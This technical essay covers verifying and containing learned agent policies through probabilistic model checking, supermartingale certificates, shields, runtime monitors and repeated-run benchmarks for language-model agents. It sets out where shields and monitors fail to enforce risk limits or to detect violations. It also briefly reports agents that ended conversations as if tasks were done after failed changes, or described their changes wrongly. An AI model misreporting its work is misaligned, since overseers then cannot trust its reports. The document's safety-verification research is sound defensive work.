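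0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If the test succeeds when the robot reaches the exit, the test's outcome set is {0.74}. May and must testing agree whenever an outcome set has a single member, so the robot passes under both with a pass mark of 0.7 and fails under both with a pass mark of 0.95. This agreement holds only for tests that make no nondeterministic choices of their own.

For longer runs, let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps. It is 1 if s is a goal state. Otherwise it is 0 when k = 0, and for larger k

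xₖ(s) = Σₛ′ P^π(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′).

As k grows, xₖ(s) approaches the probability of ever reaching the goal.

The action probabilities in this calculation are unusually reliable, because a neural policy outputs them directly and nobody has to estimate them from logs. But they describe the deployed robot's behavior only if it samples its actions from them. If it always takes its most likely action instead, it always turns left, and its probability of success is 0.8 rather than 0.74.

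### Where nondeterministic choice comes back

Now suppose nobody knows how often each side is blocked. The robot reaches the exit with probability 0.1 if the left is blocked and 0.9 if the right is. The must value, meaning the lowest outcome, is 0.1, and the may value, meaning the highest, is 0.9. If the left is blocked with probability q, the outcome is 0.9 − 0.8q, which is 0.74 when q = 0.2.

The robot that always turns left looks better when q = 0.2, but its must value is 0. The must value of a robot that turns left with probability p is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a fair coin gives the best guarantee, 0.5. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) lists adversarial environments among the reasons for using random policies.

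All these values assume that the environment blocks a side before the robot turns. If the environment can wait until the robot has turned and then block the side it chose, the lowest outcome is 0 for every policy.

An unknown starting state has the same effect as an unknown environment. In one of Bacci and Parker's tests, a car starts 3 to 10 metres behind another, at 26 to 32 metres per second. A guarantee has to hold for every combination of distance and speed, because the average over starting states could look safe even if one of them were dangerous.

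Other agents add nondeterministic choice if we don't know their policies. If we know their policies and the policies are fixed, we can include these agents in the Markov chain. But if another company runs the second robot and can update it at any time, its actions have no stable probabilities. Even when we know all the policies, the model can be too large to use, because the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

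The verifier can also introduce nondeterministic choice. It often merges states in which the policy behaves slightly differently, to make the model small enough to check. The merged model doesn't record which of the original states the agent is in, so the calculation has to allow for all of them.

### Checking a small model exactly

If the policy can reach only a modest number of states, they don't need to be merged. Gross's tool, QVerifier, starts from the initial state and follows every action the policy gives positive probability until it finds no new states. It then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of the event.

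Gross tested ordinary neural policies and policies that run on simulated quantum circuits. These are the results for the ordinary policies, with no limit on the number of steps:

| Task | Probability of reaching the goal | States | Transitions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.7 | 496 | 2,080 | 4 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.04 | 17 | 48 | 0.2 |
| Ski | 0.45 | 7 | 12 | 0.03 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road without being hit. The answer of 0.7 is exact for the model, and Gross obtained it in a container with 16 GB of memory. Gross did not try to train good policies, so the low probabilities do not indicate a flaw in the method.

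The quantum policy for Freeway reached the goal with probability 0.621, and checking it took 84 seconds because the tool had to simulate the circuit in each state. Both policies gave every action some probability, so their chains had the same 496 states and 2,080 transitions. If we ignored the probabilities and treated every choice as nondeterministic, as the 1984 theory does, the two policies would be equivalent.

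### Merging states and bounding probabilities

Gross's method requires discrete states and actions. A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a verifier cannot list its states one by one. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method for random neural policies dealt with this by calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. It works as follows:

1. Group the starting states into regions with flat sides, such as rectangles or octagons.
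2. For each region, find a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action. An optimisation program bounds the network's outputs over the whole region, and the method converts these into bounds on probabilities. For our robot, the result might be that it turns left with probability between 0.85 and 0.95.
3. If an interval is too wide, split the region and repeat step 2. The method samples the policy at 1,000 points to decide where to cut.
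4. For each action, calculate a new region that contains every state the action can lead to. Repeat the process from there until the model covers k steps.
5. Use a model checker to find the highest probability of failure that the model allows. At each step, the checker can choose any part of the current region and any probabilities within the intervals.

The finished model is an interval MDP. Bacci and Parker prove that, from every starting state, its highest failure probability is at least as high as the policy's real one. This is the safety rule from may testing with probabilities added. For example, if the model's highest failure probability is 0.05, the policy's is at most 0.05.

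They tried the method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, using a four-core PC with 64 GB of memory. The table gives some of the results.

| Task and type of region | Steps | Bound on failure | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 20 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, coarse octagons | 7 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Cruise control, fine octagons | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
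| Inverted pendulum, rectangles | 6 | 0.057 | 69 |

The two bouncing-ball rows are for the same policy and starting states. The analysis with octagons proves that the policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from merging states too crudely. A high upper bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous, and an operator who gets one should try a finer model before rejecting the policy.

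The horizons are short because the method had a three-hour time limit and the number of regions grows with each step. The errors from merging also accumulate. Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.01 at each step, but merging raises the bound to 0.03. Over 20 steps, the real probability of failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, while the bound is 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Most of the time went on building the model rather than solving it. According to *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026), model checkers can now solve MDPs with hundreds of millions of states on standard hardware. For systems that draw random values, such as the time until a component fails, the paper merges those values into intervals. The model draws an interval at random, but a scheduler then picks the exact value within it, possibly using the results of other random choices.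 The model's maximum probabilities can therefore be too high and its minimum probabilities too low, much as with a scheduler that sees a private coin.

These methods require a model of how the environment responds to each action. If no model is available, the verifier can estimate the transition probabilities from samples. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that takes two independent batches of samples for each state-action pair. It uses the second batch to calculate intervals only for a chosen set of next states, and treats every other transition as a failure. This simplification can lower the calculated probability of success but can't raise it.

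The bound has a confidence level as well as a probability. To be 99% confident that 10,000 intervals are all correct, the tool allows each one an error probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. For the robot, samples might give an interval of 0.1 to 0.3 for the probability that the left is blocked. We could then say, with the stated confidence, that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.66.

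### Proving a bound with a supermartingale

Another way to handle infinitely many states is to find a function that assigns a number to each state and tends to fall as the system runs. Such a function is called a supermartingale certificate. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use one to prove that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. Their function V is never negative and meets three conditions:

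- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at each step.

For ρ = 0.95, the second condition requires V to be at least 20 in unsafe states. Let p be the probability that V reaches 20 before the system reaches the target. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so its expected value when the first of these two events happens is at most 1. This expected value is also at least 20p, because V is at least 20 with probability p and is never negative. Hence 20p ≤ 1, so p is at most 0.05.

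This bounds the risk, but the robot could still wander forever. The third condition rules that out, because a quantity that is never negative can't keep falling by ε on average. So with probability 1, either the robot reaches the target or V reaches 20, and the robot therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.95. The proof covers runs of any length and every starting state, and it would also work for an environment with nondeterministic choices if the third condition held for each choice.

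Badings and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V. A learner proposes a network, and a verifier either proves that it meets the conditions or returns states where it doesn't. If it returns such states, the learner adjusts both V and the policy and tries again, so the final policy can differ from the original.

The verifier can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of points and requires a margin at each one. The margin depends on how far apart the points are and how steeply V can change between them. V has to be very steep when ρ is high. For a ρ of 99.9999%, it must rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones, which requires an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues replace V with its logarithm, which rises only from 0 to about 13.8. With this change and better estimates of steepness, they proved bounds as high as 99.9999%. But the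 grid still grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid over two variables has 10,000 points, and a grid over six has a trillion.

Their policies are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the environment. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) also cover random policies and propose a way to find a certificate with less computation. Reinforcement learning already estimates a policy's value function V^π, the expected total reward from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If the policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in the goal, its value rises on average as it approaches the goal, so 1/(1 − γ) − V^π, which is never negative, falls on average.

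Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, this difference is a valid certificate if the policy meets its specification with probability 1 and the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded. Their theorem covers continuous states, but their experiments use only a finite grid world, where the model checker PRISM could confirm the answers. A learned estimate of the value function would still need checking, because a small error could break the third condition.

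### How far verification scales

Most mature tools for neural policies check one decision at a time, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. Such a tool might prove that a robot never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some noise in its sensors. This kind of check needs no model of the environment, but it doesn't establish that the robot avoids collisions over a whole journey, because small errors can accumulate until the robot reaches an unsafe state, even if its policy is robust at every step.

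Even single decisions can take a long time to analyse. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding all the inputs that lead a network to an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%.

For whole runs, their survey names scalability as the main bottleneck and reports that there are no standard benchmarks. Without them, the experiments above are hard to compare, because Gross's 4 seconds and Bacci and Parker's 152 minutes are for different tasks, horizons and kinds of answer.

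*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robots. It reports that models with discrete states grow too quickly and are usually unrealistic. Methods that track whole sets of reachable states have mostly worked in small simulations, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Certificates scale better but support fewer kinds of specification. Many tools accept only fairly shallow networks with simple activation functions, but robot policies increasingly use transformers or diffusion models.

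The formula for the induced chain also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. If the policy has memory, we can include it in the state, but this makes the model much larger. For policies with recurrent networks, Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual methods also include memory states that no real history could produce. The verifier may then report a failure that can never happen. Transformers take histories of varying length as input, and these are hard to represent faithfully with existing methods.

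Simulation scales further than exact methods but gives a weaker guarantee. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) certifies a policy for a simulated humanoid by testing it on sampled scenarios. This bounds the failure probability with a chosen confidence, but only for that simulator and the distribution the scenarios were drawn from. I expect this kind of certificate to be the realistic option for a large policy, with exact methods reserved for small components.

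### What a bound is worth if the model is wrong

A proof about a model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the left side is blocked half the time rather than a fifth, the robot's probability of success is 0.5, and the calculation that gave 0.74 was correct for the model but doesn't describe the robot. The must value of 0.1 is safer because it holds for every q. But it still assumes that one side is always open, and if both sides can be blocked at once, the must value is 0.

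*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a certificate that fails in this way. A robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units forward or slips 0.01 units back at each step. In the model it slips with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 units per step on average. The distance is then a certificate that the robot reaches the target with probability 1.

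The model omits a slope in the real ground between positions 3 and 7, steepest at 5. If the slope raises the probability of slipping at position 5 to 0.35, the certificate is no longer valid, because the average progress there is only 0.003 per step. The robot still reaches the target, but more slowly. If the probability of slipping at position 5 is 1, the robot cannot get past it, even though the original proof shows that the robot reaches the target with probability 1 in the model.

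Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the deployed system for such violations. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the certificate's value will fall more slowly than required. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler's money reaches 20 units. While the certificate holds, the bets make no profit on average, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

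The monitor is much less reliable at catching real violations. In one test, the researchers weakened a controller's input by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. Three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the researchers weakened the input by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run. In a simulated building with 8% extra heat loss, only the version that gives more weight to observations from nearby states detected the violation. It did so in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. An alarm is therefore strong evidence that the certificate has failed, but an operator should not treat silence as evidence that it holds.

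The operator can also test the model against data before deployment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) does this for a policy that drives a simulated car up a hill using noisy images. It reports a lower bound on safety and a confidence that the model fits a separate set of observations. A model that allows more behaviour is more likely to fit the data but supports a weaker safety guarantee. The paper names scalability as the method's most obvious limitation, even for this small task.

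Reporting the two numbers separately is good practice for any verified policy, because "fails with probability at most 0.05" and "the model fits with 95% confidence" are different claims. Neither applies to conditions unlike those in the data, such as a road surface, a user or a second robot that the data never included.

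## A shield around a learned policy

An operator who cannot verify a learned policy can add a second component, called a shield, that checks each action before it takes effect. The shield contains the policy in the sense that it limits what the policy can do, whatever the policy has learned.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe how shields work. A shield holds a model of the task, usually a Markov decision process, from which one can calculate which actions in each state keep the safety specification achievable. If the policy selects one of these actions, the shield executes it. If not, the shield executes an allowed action instead, so the pair doesn't get stuck. (A "pre-shield" gives the policy the list of allowed actions before it chooses.)

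The calculation uses only the model of the task. The policy can therefore be a network far too large to verify, and the operator can retrain it without building a new shield.

### Shields that rule out a bad event

Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from state s. A classical shield allows an action only if the action does not raise V_min. If V_min is 0 at the start, it stays 0 in every state the shield lets the policy reach, and each of these states has at least one action that keeps it at 0. Checking one step at a time is therefore enough to keep the whole run safe. The classical shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a policy that avoids the bad states with certainty.

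We can treat this shield as a specification that offers exactly the allowed actions. Every trace of the shielded policy is then a trace of the specification, so the shielded policy is below the specification in the may preorder. This guarantees safety but not liveness, so a robot that never moves might satisfy the specification.

The drawback is that a classical shield blocks an action with even a tiny chance of disaster if a risk-free action is available. In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, a robot had to cross a slippery grid without falling into a pit. The classical shield allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that had learned to maximise reward and ignore safety.

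### Shields that bound the probability of a bad event

Often the operator can accept some risk, as long as the probability of reaching a bad state is at most a limit ν. The usual shield for this purpose, a δ-shield, blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a chosen factor.

Heck and colleagues show that this does not enforce the limit. In their example, adapted here to a robot, the route has two junctions. At each junction the robot can take a shortcut that has a 0.1 probability of crashing it, and the last stretch carries an unavoidable crash probability of 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 with no shortcuts, 0.19 with one and 0.271 with both. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the shield allows any action that at most doubles the lowest risk achievable from the robot's current position. At each junction a shortcut raises that risk from 0.1 to 0.19, so the shield allows both,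 and a robot that takes both exceeds the limit. Whether the second shortcut keeps the robot within the limit depends on whether it took the first, which a δ-shield does not record.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield with the same limitation. The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and, to keep the calculation manageable, leaves out the risk the agent has already taken. An agent that takes a new 5% risk ten times fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, even if each risk looks acceptable when the agent takes it.

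Memory helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks for which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot to the left or the right room. Each room has a harmless action and a reckless one that always causes a crash, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that is reckless in only one of the rooms crashes with probability 0.5, so a maximally permissive shield must allow it, whichever room it is. But a shield that allows both reckless actions also allows a policy that takes both and always crashes. The limit applies to the probability of a crash over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one run, so when the robot is in the left room, the shield can't determine what the policy would have done in the right one.

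### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy takes the safest actions everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk along the current run:

risk taken = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)).

Here hₖ is the run up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is its probability, and sₖ is its last state. The policy's next choice is dₖ₊₁, which can be a set of action probabilities, and Q_min is the lowest achievable risk after that choice. The shield accepts the choice as long as the total is at most ν − V_min(s₀).

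On the route with two junctions, this budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the robot takes the first shortcut with probability ½, its lowest achievable risk becomes ½ · 0.19 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.145. This is 0.045 above the minimum, which is within the budget, so the shield accepts the choice.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. The worst policy crashes with probability 0.271, so the shield accepts a risky choice only if the policy's crash probability is shown to be at least 0.071 lower. Taking the shortcut with probability ½ gives a margin of only 0.0405, so the shield rejects it.

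The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along each run are consistent with some safe policy. In the example with two rooms, each reckless action uses the whole budget of 0.5, so the optimistic shield allows both and the robot can crash every time. The pessimistic shield enforces the limit, but it blocks both reckless actions when it could safely allow one.

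A *saturated* shield is a safe shield that would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. In the example, one saturated shield allows recklessness only in the left room and another only in the right. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 in the left room and up to 0.7 in the right, for a total risk of at most ½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0.7 = 0.5. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to build one.

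Instead, they approach a saturated shield step by step, starting from the classical shield and going through a log of the agent's choices. For each choice, they calculate the worst risk any policy could create if the shield allowed that choice, and they add it only if the risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because allowing the reckless action in the left room uses up all the permitted risk. Merging two safe shields by allowing whatever either one allows can also be unsafe. If one allows the reckless action on the left and the other allows the one on the right, the merged shield allows a certain crash.

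The shield can also keep learning while the agent is in use, but only if it updates between runs. If it updated during a run, it could approve the left action in runs that go left and the right action in runs that go right.

### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the slippery grid, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task. The table shows results for the smaller drone task with a limit of 0.2 and an agent that ignores safety. The δ-shield in the table is a version that limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount rather than a factor.

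| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 23.9% |

The δ-shield had no effect here. With a limit of 0.01 on the power management task, it let a similar agent fail with probability 0.479. The shields built step by step stayed within the limit, and the two with memory allowed far more choices than the classical one. But with a limit of 0.05 on the drone task, the shield built from a log allowed only 25.9% of choices, so most of the benefit disappears when the operator tolerates little risk. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative in these tests.

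Memory did not always help. When the drone chose its actions at random and the limit was 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed 81.2% of choices and the shield with memory allowed 72.2%. A memoryless shield needs less data because it can apply what it learns about a state to every run that reaches that state.

On models with up to 87,000 states, even the slowest shield handled about 700 choices per second, so speed was not a problem. No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

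All these guarantees assume that the model of the task is correct. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes part of this assumption by learning the probabilities that matter for safety and building the shield from the learned model. The shield enforces the limit on the real task with a stated confidence, during and after training. The agent can still approach the best possible reward as the model improves. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because allowing one excellent policy is easier than allowing every safe policy.

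### Why a guarantee for the policy can fail in combination

A shield can also undo a guarantee proved for the policy alone. Without a shield, the robot that turns left at the junction with probability 0.9 reaches the exit with probability 0.74. If a shield forbids left turns because people are working there, the robot always turns right and reaches the exit with probability only 0.2.

A comparison between two policies can still hold after the operator adds a shield, even when a guarantee about one of them doesn't. Suppose policy A is below policy B in some preorder, and the operator wants to replace A with B inside the same shield. The replacement is justified if parallel composition preserves the preorder, meaning that whenever P is below Q, P | R is below Q | R for every process R. Here P | R means P running in parallel with R.

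The may and must preorders have this property, because R and a test o together make up a larger test of P. In De Nicola and Hennessy's proof this becomes:

P | R must pass o exactly when P must pass R | o.

The same is true with "may" in place of "must". This argument works only if R | o counts as a test. If an operator has compared A and B only on tests that ordinary customers could run, a shield together with a customer may not be among them, in which case the result doesn't apply.

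### Where preservation fails

The must preorder does not survive every way of combining processes. De Nicola and Hennessy's counterexample uses the CCS choice operator +. A machine that offers coffee is below one that takes an internal step and then offers coffee, because both always end up offering it. Now add tea as an alternative to each:

tea + coffee and tea + τ.coffee.

A customer who accepts only tea always gets it from the first machine. The second can take its internal step, which discards the tea option and leaves the customer stuck. The same could happen if a menu offers two agents and a new version of one does some computation before its first visible action. De Nicola and Hennessy fix this with a stricter preorder, in which P is below Q only if r + P is below r + Q for every r. The may preorder doesn't need this change, because the traces of a choice are the traces of its two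 sides.

CSP's external choice operator avoids the problem because only a visible action removes the other option. *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* proves that this operator, internal choice, probabilistic choice and parallel composition preserve simulation and failure simulation. For finite processes, these two relations are the same as the probabilistic may and must preorders, so the operators preserve those too.

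The proof for parallel composition combines the two components' failure simulations into one for the pair. Refusals are the difficult part. When the pair refuses a shared action, at least one component must be refusing it, but when the pair refuses an action that either component could perform alone, both must be refusing it. The proof therefore divides the refused actions between the components and uses each component's failure simulation to handle its share.

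Suppose A inside a shield passes a test with probability at least 0.95 under every scheduler, and A is below B in the must preorder. If all the processes are finite, B inside the same shield also passes with probability at least 0.95. This result applies directly to a shield that observes only states and selected actions. Heck and colleagues' more permissive shields can also observe the probabilities the policy gave to each action. An ordinary parallel process cannot observe these probabilities, so the theorem as stated does not cover such shields.

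Parallel composition does not preserve every reasonable comparison of random processes. For example, it does not preserve equality of trace distributions, each of which gives the probability of each trace under one scheduler. The drinks machine that chooses between coffee and tea before or while taking the coin has the same trace distributions as the one that chooses afterwards, because under randomised schedulers both can deliver coffee with any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose each machine runs in parallel with a customer who flips a coin while paying and announces the result. A scheduler can arrange coffee after every "heads" and tea after every "tails" with the late-choosing machine, but not with the early-choosing one, which has already chosen the drink when the flipped coin lands.

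*Compositionality for Probabilistic Automata* (Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager, 2003) shows that repairing this by requiring parallel composition to preserve the trace distribution preorder gives the simulation preorder. The full version, *Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts* (2007), explains that random partners and all-seeing schedulers together reveal when a process makes its choices.

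We can also weaken the comparison. Bernardo and colleagues compare the possible probabilities of one trace at a time and prove that parallel composition preserves this equivalence. But like their trace-by-trace comparison of tests, it does not compare the totals that a pass mark depends on. For systems with only probabilistic choice, *Compositionality in Coalgebraic Trace Semantics* (2026) gives a format for the rules that define an operator, and any operator whose rules fit it preserves equality of trace probabilities.

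### Monitors that only watch

A run-time monitor follows the agent's visible actions and can give a verdict, but it never blocks or replaces an action. *Testing Equivalence vs. Runtime Monitoring*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, uses a model in which the verdict can be "yes", "no" or "inconclusive", and the monitor cannot change it later. If the agent does something the monitor has no rule for, the monitor stops with "inconclusive" and the agent carries on. A test, by contrast, can hold up the process by not taking part in an action.

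Aceto and colleagues prove that these basic monitors give exactly the may preorder. P is below Q if and only if every monitor that can reject P can also reject Q, and the same holds for acceptance. This is because a monitor's verdict depends only on the trace it has observed, and every trace has a monitor that detects it.

Basic monitors therefore cannot distinguish the machine that lets the customer choose a drink from the one that chooses internally. A monitor has to detect refusals to tell them apart. For example, it can reject a machine that refuses coffee after the coin goes in. This monitor can reject the second machine but never the first.

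With monitors of this kind, P is below Q in the must preorder exactly when every monitor that can reject Q can also reject P. The theorem assumes that processes cannot diverge and have finitely many possible steps in each state, and that monitors check refusals only at the end of a trace. Monitors that could check a refusal, watch more actions and then check again would distinguish more processes than must testing does.

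A basic monitor needs only an ordinary log of the agent's actions. Must testing also depends on what the agent would have refused, which such a log doesn't record. To monitor for must-style failures, an operator has to record which actions were available at each point, or probe the agent to find out.

### When both parties need to succeed

So far only the test has had a goal, but when two agents work together, for instance to book a hotel room, each may have its own. *Mutually Testing Processes* (Bernardi and Hennessy, 2015) calls the process under test a server and the test a client, and defines three preorders. In each, a party succeeds only if it reaches its goal in every complete run.

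| Preorder | P is below Q if |
|---|---|
| Server | every client that succeeds with P also succeeds with Q |
| Client | P succeeds with a server only if Q does too |
| Peer | every partner that achieves mutual success with P also achieves it with Q |

The server preorder is the ordinary must preorder. The peer preorder requires both parties to succeed, though not at the same moment.

Suppose a travel agent reaches its goal as soon as it has a price, but will still confirm the booking if the hotel asks. A new version stops once it has the price. As a client, the new version is at least as good as the old one, because it succeeds wherever the old one did. But the hotel needs the confirmation and never gets it from the new version, so the old version is not below the new one in the peer preorder. Bernardi and Hennessy prove that the peer preorder implies the client preorder, and they use an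 example of this form to show that the converse fails.

Some clients are not guaranteed to succeed with any server. For example, a customer might pay, privately settle on coffee or tea, and accept whichever drink arrives, but be happy only with the right one. No machine can guarantee success, because the customer's choice is hidden from it. In the client preorder, this customer is therefore no better than one who never succeeds. Bernardi and Hennessy's characterisation of the client preorder has to leave out such behaviour, which makes it more complicated than the one for servers. The choice operator + also does not always preserve the client and peer preorders, and Bernardi and Hennessy use the same remedy as De Nicola and Hennessy.

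An operator who replaces one of two cooperating agents can use the server preorder to check that the partner still succeeds, and the client preorder to check that the new agent does too. If the old agent is below the new one in both preorders, then it is also below the new one in the peer preorder.

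## Language-model agents run many times on the same task

Exact verification requires a model of the agent and its surroundings, which is usually impractical to build for a language-model agent that talks to customers and calls tools. Operators instead run the agent several times on the same task and count the successes. They use the counts to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. These measures resemble may and must testing, but a high pass^k is not a must result, because must testing requires every possible run to succeed.

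### Estimating the two measures

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For k = 1 both equal p. With p = 0.5 and k = 3, pass@3 is 0.875 and pass^3 is 0.125.

The operator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from c successes in n runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimators:

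pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 runs. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five runs, 252 contain only successes and another 252 contain only failures. The estimates are therefore 1.6% for pass^5 and 98.4% for pass@5.

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment they average to the true values. A simpler estimate of pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ, which gives 3.1% in the example, almost twice the unbiased estimate. It is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the kth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

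Both measures require repeated runs of the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that check one program on n test cases and count the test cases as n attempts. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run.

### Twenty runs on each of 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called Thinkingbox. Its 507 tasks are set in five fictional businesses: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

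In each run, the agent talks to a simulated user, played by GPT-5.4-mini, and can look up or change records through tools. The opening request is always the same, but the user gives some facts only if the agent asks for them. In one failed run, an employee wanted more access to an admin panel. The agent correctly established that the employee qualified and tried to grant the access, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent did not recover from the error.

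Every run starts with a fresh copy of the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agent can take any route to that result, but it fails if it gets a value wrong, misses a required change or makes an extra one. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final reply, for example to see whether it discloses confidential information. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes passes even if it describes them wrongly to the user.

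Grading the conversation alone would be much easier, but misleading. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then closed the conversation normally, as if it had finished the job.

The table shows the results for five models. The last three columns count tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Passed every run | Passed some runs | Passed no run |
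|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of the 18 models, but its pass^20 is only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 leads on both pass@1 and pass^20, although it never solved 106 of the tasks.

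The reported pass^20 figures for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues chose the simple estimate (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of successes in 20 runs, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with a failure. Under the simple estimate, a task with 19 successes contributes 0.36. Kimi-K3 passed every run on 13.4% of tasks (68 of 507), and the other 4.2 points of its figure come from tasks it sometimes failed. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, its share of tasks with no failures. The simple estimate could give this number only if none of the 160 tasks it sometimes passed had 16 or more successes. That is very unlikely because those tasks averaged 12 successes, so the paper probably used the unbiased formula here. A fairer comparison is the share of tasks with no failures, which is 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 13.4% for Kimi-K3.

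### Agents with the same average can behave very differently

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra passed every run on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 and failed every run on nearly five times as many.

We can tell from Kimi-K3's averages alone that its tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If it had succeeded with probability 0.5737 on every task, its pass^20 would be

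0.5737²⁰ ≈ 0.000015,

or 0.0015%, and its pass@20 would be almost exactly 100%. The true pass^20 is thousands of times higher because the easy tasks contribute nearly all of it. For example, an agent with success probabilities of 1 and 0.15 on two tasks has an average of 0.575, but its average pass^20 is 50%.

Coding agents show the same pattern. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 284 software engineering tasks, such as writing tests or reorganising code. Even the best agents' scores fell by 30–50% when all three runs had to succeed. GPT-5.4's score fell from 43.49% to 29.2%, still far above the 8.2% expected if all tasks were equally difficult.

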